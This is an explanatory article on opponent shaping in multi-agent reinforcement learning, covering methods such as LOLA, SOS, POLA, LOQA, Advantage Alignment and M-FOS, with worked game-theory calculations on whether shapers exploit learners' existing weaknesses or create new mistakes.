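# Opponent shaping: steering what another agent learns, and whether this creates mistakes it would not have made

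## Playing against a learner and changing what it learns

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn while interacting with one another. An agent using one of these methods chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent learns, and so how that agent will play later. Most of the literature builds on LOLA, a method that looks ahead through one learning step of the other agent. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. Researchers have used shaping both to bring self-interested learners to cooperate and to take payoff from them. A learner that loses payoff this way must be playing in a way that lowers its own payoff, which raises the question of whether it already had that fault or the shaper caused it.

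### Two small games

Much of the work uses repeated games: the same players meet in the same simple game round after round, see what happened, and add up their payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Foerster and many later researchers use (the row player's payoff comes first), it looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
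|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, −2 instead of −3 if it defects). Two players who reason this way get −2 each, although they would have got −1 each by cooperating. When the game is repeated, a player can make its behaviour depend on what the other did before. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 a round, and two players who always defect average −2. Both pairs are Nash equilibria of the endlessly repeated game, meaning that neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

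Matching pennies is simpler and purely competitive. Each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. An opponent can exploit any bias towards heads or tails, so the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time. The value of the game, meaning each player's expected payoff when both play optimally, is 0.

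### Policies, update rules and the naive learner

A policy is a rule, set by parameters, that an agent uses to choose its actions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues use policies with five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. An update rule is the procedure that changes those parameters after the agent sees how play went. The distinction matters because an agent's update rule can later spoil a faultless policy.

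The standard victim in shaping experiments is the naive learner. Write θ for its parameters, φ for the other player's, and V(θ, φ) for the payoff it expects when the two policies meet. After each stretch of play it takes one gradient step,

θ ← θ + δ · ∂V(θ, φ)/∂θ,

where δ is the step size. In words, it nudges each parameter in the direction that would have raised its own payoff against the policy the other player has just used. The other player's φ enters the calculation as a constant. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, still use essentially this definition, with one exact gradient step after each match.

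Treating the opponent as fixed is a sensible way to improve if the opponent's strategy really doesn't change, but it can go wrong when the opponent is learning too. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma mostly teach each other to defect, and in Foerster's experiments each ended up with close to −2 a round. No shaper was present, so naive learners can do badly without one.

### Using the parameters and moving them

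Suppose a learner in matching pennies plays heads 60% of the time. An opponent who wins by matching can play heads every round and gain 0.2 per round on average. This is a best response, the policy that earns the most against a given opponent policy. It exploits the learner's current parameters, not how the learner updates them. The opponent would gain more over time against a machine fixed at 60% heads, because the machine would never correct the bias.

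A more careful opponent predicts the learner's parameters after the next update and prepares a response to them. Foerster and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier work of this kind by Zhang and Lesser, which takes the predicted update as given. A shaper treats the update as something it can influence. The learner's next parameters depend on what the shaper does now, so a move that gains nothing immediately, or even loses, can be worth making for the parameter change it causes.

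An experiment can test for this by stopping the shaper from changing. Lee and colleagues did so with DUOS, an update rule found by automated search. The search rewarded only the agent's total return over a long series of matches, not shaping itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. By the end of fifty matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When they replayed the series with DUOS's policy frozen, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. They conclude that the cooperation came from how DUOS's policy changed over time, not from its final strategy alone.

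The gap is large enough to be convincing on that point, but some other fixed policy might have drawn out as much cooperation. Tit-for-tat, for example, is a fixed policy that also rewards cooperation.

### A worked example in matching pennies

Matching pennies is a small enough game to work through shaping by hand. Two players each show heads or tails. The shaper gets +1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the learner gets the opposite. If the learner shows heads with probability q, the shaper's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. The learner starts at q = 0.5, where the shaper expects 0 from heads, tails or any mixture of the two, so no opponent can exploit this policy.

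Suppose the learner updates q by a gradient step after every round. When the opponent plays heads, the learner's payoff is 1 − 2q, which has slope −2, so a step size of 0.05 lowers q by 0.1. When the opponent plays tails, the slope is +2 and q rises by 0.1.

In round one the shaper plays heads. It earns 0, and q falls to 0.4. In round two it plays tails against a learner that now shows tails 60% of the time, and earns 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The update after this round raises q back to 0.5, and the cycle can start again. The shaper gains an average of 0.1 a round in a game whose value is 0. After a hundred rounds it has won 10 points from the learner.

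Each of the learner's updates was reasonable on its own, because it raised the learner's payoff against the move the learner had just seen, but the updates always came one move late. The shaper's first move brought no immediate advantage, since heads and tails both earned 0 at that point. Its only value was in pushing q off centre.

An opponent with no plan, who takes whatever pays best this round and plays heads when there is a tie, would go through the same cycle and earn the same 0.1 a round. The example is therefore too small to distinguish an opponent who plans ahead from one who happens to profit by taking the best immediate payoff. It does show that the gain comes from the learner's movement. If each update shifts q by an amount s, the second round pays 2s and the average gain is s a round. Halving the update to 0.05 halves the gain to 0.05, and switching learning off removes it. Pushing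 the learner further doesn't help either. Two heads followed by two tails pay 0, −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2, which again averages 0.1 a round.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) prove the same thing in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* for multiplicative weights, a widely used update rule that gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the payoff it would have earned so far. With step size η, alternating between the two coins earns tanh(η)/2 a round, roughly η/2 when η is small. The paper also shows that nobody can earn anything in matching pennies against an idealised learner that adjusts continuously instead of in steps. In any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, a learner that updates in steps can lose at most η/2 a round more than the continuous one. The 0.1 in the example therefore comes from the learner updating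 in finite steps.

With smaller steps, a learner that starts with a bad bias takes longer to lose it, so the usual compromise is a step size that shrinks as play goes on. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies such learners, using a penalty kick to illustrate matching pennies. The goalkeeper leans towards the side that would have been better to cover in past kicks, and the kicker knows this. Neither dive is a bad choice at equilibrium, but by alternating sides the kicker profits from "the learner's movement rather than its location". Under the paper's conditions, the total profit grows at least in proportion to the sum of the step sizes. This holds even when the learner sees only noisy payoffs, although the effect can weaken for one kind of noise. On the standard schedule, the step size falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so the sum keeps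 growing while the gain per round falls towards zero.

A cautious step size does not protect every learner, though. In *Playing is believing* (2001), Chang and Kaelbling tested an exploiting agent against a "policy hill-climber", which shifts its probabilities by a fixed amount towards whichever action currently looks best, however slight the advantage. The exploiter plays a decoy policy that draws the learner to one extreme, gradually returning to an even mix as it does so to limit its losses. It then switches to the policy that beats the learner's current one. For matching pennies, they calculated that the exploiter could win at most 1/6 a round on average. In the experiment, where it had to estimate the learner's policy and learning rate from past moves, it averaged 0.08.

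The learner's step size does not appear in that bound, which suggests that a slower hill-climber would only lengthen the cycle and lose the same amount per round. The gradient learner is safer because its steps shrink with the incentive to move, so an opponent who plays close to fifty-fifty barely changes its strategy. The hill-climber moves at full speed even when the incentive is tiny. How much a shaper can take therefore depends on the learner's update rule as well as on how fast the learner applies it.

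### Three yardsticks for a mistake

Calling the learner's loss a mistake means measuring its payoff against something, and there are at least three candidates.

One baseline is the payoff the same learner would have reached without the shaper, starting from the same parameters and using the same update rule. This is the natural baseline for measuring harm, but another player has to replace the shaper, and the payoff depends on which player that is. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner paired with its own copy gets about −2, which is a low standard. Paired with a patient tit-for-tat player, it might learn to cooperate and get close to −1.

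Another is the security level, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma it is −2, which a player secures by always defecting. In matching pennies it is 0, which a player secures by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. The security level depends only on the game, not on who is playing.

Finally, the distance from a best response is how much more the learner could have earned against the policy the other player was actually using.

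These measures can give different answers even in a simple case. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the learner always defects, the learner gets −2 a round after the first round. That equals its security level and is about what it would have got against a copy of itself, so by either of those measures it has made no mistake. But cooperating would have brought −1 a round, so the learner gets one point a round less than it would with a best response.

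In the matching-pennies cycle, the learner averages −0.1, which is 0.1 below both its security level and what it would have averaged against an opponent tossing a fair coin. How far it falls short of a best response depends on how the shaper's policy is defined. The learner is 1.1 short if the policy is the exact sequence of moves played, since a perfect reply to that sequence earns +1 every time, but 0.1 short if the policy is to play heads half the time.

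A learner that falls below its security level must be at least as far below a best response, because it could have played the policy that guarantees the security level. But a learner can fall short of a best response without falling below its security level, as the tit-for-tat case shows. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a naive learner scored −2.14 in the prisoner's dilemma against M-FOS, a shaper that learns over whole learning histories. That is below the −2 the naive learner could have guaranteed itself, so it also fell short of a best response. It also did worse than the −1.98 it got against another naive learner.

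They then gave M-FOS a harder opponent, one that sees the shaper's next policy and computes a near-exact best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. Under the payoff table, the other player then averaged at most about −1.58, which it would get if both cooperated in 71% of rounds and the shaper alone defected in the rest. By construction, this player was at or very near a best response, and a best response cannot score below the security level. Although the result is lopsided, it is hard to find a mistake here by either of those standards.

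### Exposed weakness and created mistake

The literature has no settled terms for this distinction, so these are working definitions. An exposed weakness is a shortfall that was already in the learner's policy before it met the opponent, and that the opponent reveals. A created mistake is a shortfall in the learner's policy that the learner would not have had without the shaper.

A learner that starts matching pennies with q = 0.4 already has a weakness, because any opponent who happens to play tails wins 0.2 from it on average in the first round. The learner in the worked example started with q = 0.5 and had no such weakness. Its policy leaned towards tails in the second round because the shaper's first move had pushed it there, so at first sight the shaper seems to have created the mistake.

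An opponent who tossed a fair coin would also have shown heads in some first rounds, and q would have dropped to 0.4. This would not have lowered the learner's average payoff, because the coin-tosser's next move is as likely to be heads as tails. The lean is therefore a fault that can appear without a shaper if judged by the security level, but if judged by payoff, it becomes a loss only when an opponent's next move exploits it. Both definitions look for the fault in the learner's policy, which was sound at the start. But the update rule, which shifts q by 0.1 after a single move, was in place before the shaper began to play.

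Three views of shaping differ largely in where they place the fault. The first is that shaping creates mistakes the learner would not have made. M-FOS's −2.14 is evidence for this view, and so is *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), in which language-model shapers averaged 0.98 a step in matching pennies, where the maximum is 1, regardless of their opponents' initial policy. The second view is that the mistake was already in the learning rule and the shaper only exploits it. This is closest to the theory of play against no-regret learners, whose regret (how much more the best single fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves) becomes negligible per round. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, an opponent can secure nearly the Stackelberg value against any such learner, which is the most it could earn by publicly committing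 to a strategy and letting the other side best-respond. Whether it can earn much more depends on the learning rule it faces, as Assos and colleagues recount. The third view is that the learner may have made no real mistake, because shaping can leave it better off. In the experiments of Foerster and colleagues, a naive learner averaged −1.54 in the prisoner's dilemma against LOLA and −1.99 against another naive learner, although LOLA itself did better than the learner it shaped, averaging −1.28.

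## Shaping by looking ahead through the other agent's gradient step

Anyone who knows a naive learner's payoffs, parameters and step size can predict its next update. LOLA uses that prediction to choose a policy that will change the update.

### Deriving the rule

The shaper has parameters θ¹ and expected payoff V¹, and the learner has parameters θ² and expected payoff V². The symbols ∇₁ and ∇₂ denote gradients with respect to θ¹ and θ².

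A naive learner in the shaper's place would climb V¹(θ¹, θ²), its payoff against the other player as that player is now. Foerster and colleagues have the shaper climb a different quantity:

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).

This is the payoff the shaper would get after the learner's next update, Δθ². To make it easier to handle, they use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line:

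V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The approximation is good when Δθ² is small. They then assume that the learner is naive, so that its step is

Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²),

where η is the learner's step size. The shaper's parameters θ¹ appear inside this expression, because the direction that raises the learner's payoff depends on the policy it is playing against.

The last step is to differentiate with respect to θ¹. In the second term of the expansion, θ¹ occurs both in Δθ² and in ∇₂V¹, so the product rule gives two pieces. Foerster and colleagues keep the piece that comes from Δθ² and drop the other, because they want the rule to concentrate on the direction of the learner's step. With δ for the shaper's own step size, the result is

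θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

The term with ∇₁V¹ is the ordinary gradient step. In the shaping term, ∇₂V¹ measures how the shaper's payoff would change if the learner's parameters moved, so it points in the direction that would raise that payoff. The cross-derivative ∇₁∇₂V² measures how much the learner's gradient changes when the shaper changes its policy. The product is large only if moving the learner would benefit the shaper and the shaper can influence how the learner moves. The factor η scales the whole shaping term because the shaper can gain little from influencing a learner that barely moves.

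In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper gains if the learner cooperates more often. If the shaper becomes more likely to cooperate after the learner has cooperated, it raises the learner's return from cooperating, which shifts the learner's gradient toward cooperation. The shaping term can therefore push the shaper toward reciprocity even where its ordinary gradient favours defection.

The shaper can influence the learner only by changing which direction raises the learner's payoff. But the rule doesn't require the learner to end up better off, because the shaper uses V² only to predict the learner's step.

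### Matching pennies with numbers

In matching pennies, each policy is a single probability of playing heads, p for the shaper and q for the learner. Their expected payoffs are V¹ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1) and V² = −V¹. If p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the shaper wins 0.08 a round on average. Its ordinary gradient for p is 2(2q − 1) = +0.4, because playing heads more often would win more against a learner that plays heads more than half the time.

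The shaper now adds the shaping term, with a look-ahead step η of 0.1. Its payoff rises with q at a rate of 2(2p − 1) = 0.8, so it gains if the learner shows heads more often. The cross-derivative is −4, so any increase in p shifts the learner's gradient towards tails. The shaping term is 0.8 × (−4) × 0.1 = −0.32, which brings the total to +0.08. The shaper still moves towards heads, but at a fifth of its speed without the term.

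If both players follow the LOLA rule with δ = 0.1, they move from (0.7, 0.6) to about (0.71, 0.50), closer to the equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5). Two naive learners with the same step size would move to (0.74, 0.52), further from it. Over many updates, the LOLA players spiral towards the equilibrium, while the naive players spiral away. The learner already favoured heads before the shaper moved, and mutual shaping helps to remove this bias, so shaping creates no mistake in this case.

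If we continue the same arithmetic with one LOLA player and one naive learner, play circles the equilibrium without converging to it, and the LOLA player averages a little under 0.02 a round. The learner loses a little because it reacts late, as in the earlier two-move cycle.

At p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped equals −0.32, the same as the term they kept. Including it would bring the total to −0.24, so the shaper would move away from heads. It would also make the circling against a naive learner die out.

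### What the first experiments found

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the endlessly repeated versions of both games, 50 times for each pairing. With exact gradients, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, and two naive learners averaged −1.98. They report the probability of tit-for-tat as 81% for LOLA agents and 20.8% for naive learners. The payoffs are safer evidence than these percentages, which must rest on a loose criterion. If a fifth of the naive pairs had really settled into mutual tit-for-tat, the naive learners' average would have been about −1.8.

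Foerster and colleagues counted 98.8% of LOLA agents as playing the equilibrium in matching pennies, and none of the naive learners. The naive learners drifted to nearly deterministic strategies that were easy to exploit, and their payoffs varied widely between runs. The researchers suggest, in line with the small calculation above, that a LOLA agent avoids exploiting a bias now because it anticipates that doing so would leave it more exploitable after the opponent's next update.

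They also paired different learners in the prisoner's dilemma, including a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its opponent is a LOLA agent instead of a naive learner. The table gives the average payoff per round to the player named on the left.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
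| **Second-order LOLA** | −1.46 | −1.17 | not reported |

LOLA did better than naive learning against all three opponents, so a player choosing between the two rules would pick LOLA. Second-order LOLA did not benefit from its extra level of reasoning. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 LOLA earned against itself, and also did worse than LOLA against the naive learner. Foerster and colleagues read this as an encouraging sign that a pair of LOLA agents might be stable, with no reason for an arms race.

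That is a narrow test, as they acknowledge. Both versions follow the slope at the current point, and an opponent that searched more widely might still exploit LOLA, as M-FOS later did.

In the paper's round-robin tournament, LOLA faced learners from the earlier literature: two Q-learners (agents that estimate how much each action is worth), a policy hill-climber of the kind Chang and Kaelbling had exploited, and WoLF, which changes its learning rate depending on whether it is winning. Every pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA had the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. It finished near the middle in matching pennies, which is unsurprising because it moves toward the equilibrium in a zero-sum game and so misses chances to exploit weak opponents.

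The largest test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

### Where the look-ahead breaks down

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it ignores changes in the learner that would help it only after, say, twenty updates. It therefore has little influence when the assumed step is small. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) compared several look-ahead methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and all of them ended in mutual defection with an assumed step size of 0.03. This is a problem for LOLA because its Taylor expansion is accurate for small steps, while cooperation seems to need large ones.

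The exact rule also requires the learner's payoff function and current parameters, which a real opponent would have no reason to reveal. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from observed play. With these estimates, the share of coins picked up in the Coin Game that were the agent's own colour fell from about 80% to about 60%. Part of the difficulty is that many settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, so observation alone cannot identify the right one.

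In larger games the agent has to estimate the cross-derivative from sampled play, and second derivatives estimated this way are noisy. Even in the simple prisoner's dilemma, switching from exact to sampled gradients lowered the paper's tit-for-tat figure from 81% to 66.4%. Foerster, Chen and colleagues say in *Learning to model other minds*, a summary on OpenAI's website, that LOLA works best with large batches of complete games and so needs a lot of memory and computing time.

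When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. This error did little apparent harm in the early results, where two LOLA agents cooperated more than any other pairing, but one can construct games in which they do badly.

### Shapers that harm each other

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) describes a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. They pedal with forces x and y, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The first rider wants to minimise (x + y)² − 2x and the second (x + y)² − 2y. Both suffer if their forces don't cancel, but each prefers to be the one pedalling forwards.

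Ordinary gradient learners can converge to any point on the line x + y = 1, where their losses sum to zero. Two LOLA agents with step size α converge to x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). For α = 0.1 the sum is 4/3, and the riders lose 4/9 each on average. Each pedals harder because it expects the other to give way, but neither does. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

At that point either rider could ease off and reduce its loss by 1/9, so neither is playing a best response. The mistake is the shapers' own, but shaping clearly causes it, since neither rider would make it without the shaping term.

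Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), restores the part of the derivative that the original LOLA dropped and multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. At p = 1 the agent shapes at full strength, and at p = 0 it does no shaping and uses LookAhead, Letcher and colleagues' name for Zhang and Lesser's earlier method. SOS lowers p when the shaping term would otherwise make the update point against LookAhead's direction. It also shrinks p towards zero as the players' ordinary gradients vanish, so that shaping cannot push them away from a point where neither has a reason to move.

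With small enough steps, SOS provably converges from nearby starting points to stable fixed points, which are roughly the multi-player equivalent of local minima. Over 300 runs of the tandem game, its average loss was 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS did about as well as LOLA, whereas LookAhead agents mostly defected, so the cooperation depended on the shaping term.

Willi and colleagues tested whether the arrogance came from each agent's false belief that the other was naive. Higher-order LOLA tries to correct this belief by having each agent assume that its opponent is a LOLA agent, then a second-order LOLA agent, and so on. If the resulting updates converge, the two players' assumptions about each other agree in the limit. But the updates don't always converge. In the tandem game with a step size of 1, part of the predicted update doubles with every level.

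COLA avoids the infinite regress by training two neural networks, one to produce each player's update, and penalising any gap between a player's update and the one it should make given the other's. In matching pennies with a very large look-ahead step, COLA converged, while LOLA and SOS mostly did not. In the prisoner's dilemma with a large step, COLA agents earned close to the best possible total, although the paper describes their strategy inconsistently, as similar to tit-for-tat in one place and not tit-for-tat in another.

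Making the players' updates consistent with each other did not remove the arrogance. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can still push both players away from stable fixed points, and their tandem experiments show this happening. Two shapers can predict each other correctly and still make each other worse off, so the false assumption about the other player cannot be the whole explanation.

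### The same policy written in different parameters

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a different weakness, which is that LOLA is sensitive to how a policy is parameterized. Neural networks with different weights but identical probabilities of cooperating had very different policies after one LOLA update. The researchers also applied an invertible transformation to the five parameters of a simple prisoner's dilemma policy. The agents could still express every policy they could before, but LOLA now failed to find tit-for-tat in any of 20 runs.

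The cause is that LOLA measures the size of a step in parameters. Zhao and colleagues' method, POLA, measures it in behaviour. At each update the agent looks for new parameters that minimise

L¹(new θ¹, predicted θ²) + β D(old policy, new policy),

where L¹ is the agent's loss (its payoff with the sign reversed), D measures how much its action probabilities have changed, and β sets the penalty for changing them. The agent predicts that the other player will solve a problem of the same form. Since every term depends on what the policies do and not on how the parameters encode them, equivalent policies have equivalent updates. This also makes estimating the opponent easier, because any set of weights that reproduces its behaviour will serve.

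An agent can rarely solve this problem exactly, so the practical versions take repeated gradient steps towards a solution. They still did much better than LOLA. With recurrent networks that could see the whole history of the prisoner's dilemma, POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against an opponent that always defected. LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally. Each POLA update requires a great many simulated games.

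This result also limits what we can conclude from a single LOLA experiment. Where a shaped learner ends up can depend on how the programmer represented its policy, so a payoff such as the −1.54 that a naive learner earned against LOLA is specific to the set-up that produced it.

### Influencing what actions are worth

Later methods stopped simulating the learner's gradient step. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) uses Q-values instead. An action's Q-value is the total payoff a player can expect if it takes that action now and then carries on playing. *LOQA* assumes that the opponent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q), so actions with higher Q-values are more likely. The shaper's policy affects those Q-values. If the shaper starts to defect after the opponent defects, defection becomes worth less to the opponent, which will then learn to defect less often.

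LOQA's calculation needs no second derivatives and no imagined update. Its agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma after about 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Training in the Coin Game took two hours, compared with eight for POLA. There, LOQA agents earned an average reward of about 0.3 against each other, where unconditional cooperators would get 0.35, and lost only 0.05 on average against an agent that always defected.

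The change of assumption matters to whether shaping produces mistakes. A learner that follows its Q-values moves towards actions that earn more reward against the shaper's current policy. If the shaper keeps that policy, the learner's response is hard to call an error, even when the shaper benefits from it. LOLA's objective, by contrast, also rewards a shaper for getting the learner to take a bad next step.

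Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to one extra term in a standard learning rule. The rule uses advantages: a player's advantage at step t, written A¹ₜ for the shaper and A²ₜ for the opponent, is how much better the actions just taken are for that player than what it could expect on average from the same situation. An ordinary learner makes an action more likely when its own advantage is positive. An Advantage Alignment agent replaces its own advantage with

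A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ.

γ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to distant steps, and β sets the strength of shaping. The bracket adds up the shaper's past advantages, so it measures how well the game has been going for the shaper. The formula multiplies this sum by the opponent's current advantage.

Duque and colleagues derive it by starting with LOQA's model of the opponent and ignoring the denominator that makes its probabilities add up to 1. The rest depends on how the shaper's later actions change the opponent's Q-values. Suppose the opponent did something at step k that was good for the shaper. To make the opponent more likely to do it again, the shaper should favour later actions that give the opponent a positive advantage. If the opponent's action was bad for the shaper, the shaper should instead favour later actions that hurt the opponent. Adding up these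 effects over all earlier steps gives the bracket.

For example, let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose there has been one earlier step. The shaper is considering an action that benefits itself a little (A¹ₜ = 0.2) and hurts the opponent (A²ₜ = −0.5). If the earlier step went well for the shaper, with an advantage of 1, the bracket is 0.9 and A*ₜ = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.205, so the shaper becomes less likely to take the action. If the earlier step went badly, with an advantage of −1, A*ₜ is +0.605 and the shaper becomes much more likely to take it. This is the pattern of tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues' trained agents play a strategy close to it.

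They also prove that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form, under a restrictive assumption about how the policy depends on its parameters, and that LOQA's term differs from theirs only by a scaling factor. They further prove that the extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, which removes the problem LOLA had in the tandem game. But always defecting is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the term will not move two players away from it if they already always defect.

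Advantage Alignment still relies on private information, because the shaper needs the opponent's rewards to estimate the opponent's advantages. In one bargaining experiment, Duque and colleagues made both players' valuations public because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair edge over ordinary learners.

The method is still in use. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to language models, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends it to more than two players. In that version, the shaper multiplies the same bracket by each other player's advantage and adds up the results. Because the bracket measures how well the shaper has done but not who was responsible, the extra term can favour actions that hurt players who did the shaper no harm.

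### Learning from longer histories

The methods above mostly replace or refine the imagined update. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that estimates the gradient of the shaper's payoff while accounting for the other agent's actual learning, which happens by trial and error over many noisy games. The estimate is unbiased (correct on average) and needs no second or higher derivatives.

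The shaper's policy is a sequence model, a network that takes in a long record of past play. This record contains evidence of how the other agent has been changing, so the shaper can respond to learning that spans many updates. The shaper also no longer has to read the other agent's parameters or assume that the next update will be a single naive step.

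## The view that shaping creates mistakes the learner would not have made

The best evidence for this view comes from shapers trained over another agent's whole learning history. A shaper that plans over a hundred updates can use some of them to teach the learner a habit and the rest to profit from that habit. By contrast, LOLA plans for a single update, and the naive learner it shaped in the prisoner's dilemma did better than it would have against another naive learner.

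### How M-FOS trains a shaper

M-FOS puts one game inside another. The inner game is an ordinary repeated game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and one complete play of it is an episode. In the outer game, each episode is a single step. The shaper's move in the outer game is to choose a policy for the next episode, and its reward is what that policy earns. In the small games that Lu and colleagues studied, one run goes like this:

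1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play an episode.
3. The learner changes its parameters by its own update rule.
4. The shaper's network reads the two policies that the players have just used and outputs the shaper's next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the learner has made 100 updates.
6. Only then does the training algorithm adjust the shaper's network, and a new run begins with a new random learner.

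Write θ¹ₜ and θ²ₜ for the shaper's and the learner's parameters in episode t, and f for the learner's update rule, so that θ²ₜ₊₁ = f(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ). The training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected value of

Σₜ V¹(θ¹ₜ, θ²ₜ),

the shaper's total payoff over the whole run. An episode in which the shaper earns little can still be worthwhile if it moves θ² somewhere more profitable for later episodes.

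The shaper needs neither a formula for f nor its derivatives, which is why Lu and colleagues call the method model-free. It learns what f does by observing its effect on many learners. But it has privileged information in the small games, because its network takes the learner's parameters as input. In the larger Coin Game, the input is only a record of past play.

Lu and colleagues trained the network separately with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and with a genetic algorithm. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update changes the policy. The genetic algorithm makes about two thousand random variants of the network and uses the best ones to produce the next generation. The paper's main tables report whichever method did better against each opponent, which affects how to read the results.

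### A hundred updates in the prisoner's dilemma

M-FOS averaged −0.51 a round against the naive learner that got −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself.

The players' payoffs differ only when one cooperates and the other defects, and then they differ by 3. The gap of 1.63 between these two averages therefore means that the learner cooperated while M-FOS defected in at least 54% of rounds.

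Lu and colleagues' plots of one run show M-FOS playing tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates often enough. It then switches repeatedly between outright defection and a policy that rewards cooperation less generously than tit-for-tat does. The learner's policy swings back and forth in response.

A simplified calculation shows how switching can push a learner's payoff below −2. Under these payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose the learner cooperates with probability c in every round of a long episode. If the shaper plays tit-for-tat, the learner loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains 2 in return, so its payoff rises with c at a rate of 1. If the shaper always defects, the learner gains nothing in return, and its payoff falls with c at the same rate. With a step size of 0.1, a tit-for-tat episode raises c by 0.1 and a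 defecting episode lowers it by 0.1.

Suppose the learner starts at c = 0.9 and the shaper defects for one episode. The shaper averages −0.2 and the learner −2.9, and c then falls to 0.8. In the next episode the shaper plays tit-for-tat, both players average −1.2, and c returns to 0.9. Over the two episodes, the shaper averages −0.7 and the learner −2.05.

If the step size were 0.3, the learner would average −2.15. The average drops below −2 because the learner reacts one episode late, as in the two-move cycle in matching pennies. Lu and colleagues explain their own result the same way, as does the Cooperative AI Foundation's article on M-FOS, *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. In both accounts, the naive learner's gradient steps are too small to reach the best response in one update.

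In this example the learner's policy is faulty when the loss occurs, because it cooperates 90% of the time with a player that never cooperates. Two naive learners usually teach each other to defect, so neither has any cooperation to exploit. Here the learner picked up cooperation from the shaper's earlier tit-for-tat play, so its faulty policy fits the definition of a created mistake.

### Extortion works on a learner that makes no mistake

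Much of what M-FOS earns doesn't depend on the learner being slow. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can, without the other's agreement, enforce a linear relationship between their two long-run payoffs. Theorists call such strategies zero-determinant strategies. Extortion is the kind that makes cooperating the other player's best reply while taking the larger share of the gains. If U¹ and U² are the long-run payoffs of the extortioner and the other player, extortion enforces

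U¹ + 2 = χ (U² + 2), with χ greater than 1.

Both brackets measure gains over mutual defection, and χ is how many times larger the extortioner's gain is.

One extortion strategy for these payoffs is to defect whenever the other player has just defected and to cooperate five times out of seven when it has just cooperated. Each time the other player cooperates, it loses 1 and gets back 10/7 on average, a net gain of 3/7. The extortioner receives 2 and loses 5/7 on average by cooperating in return, a net gain of 9/7, which is three times as much. If the other player always cooperates, it averages −1.57 and the extortioner averages −0.71.

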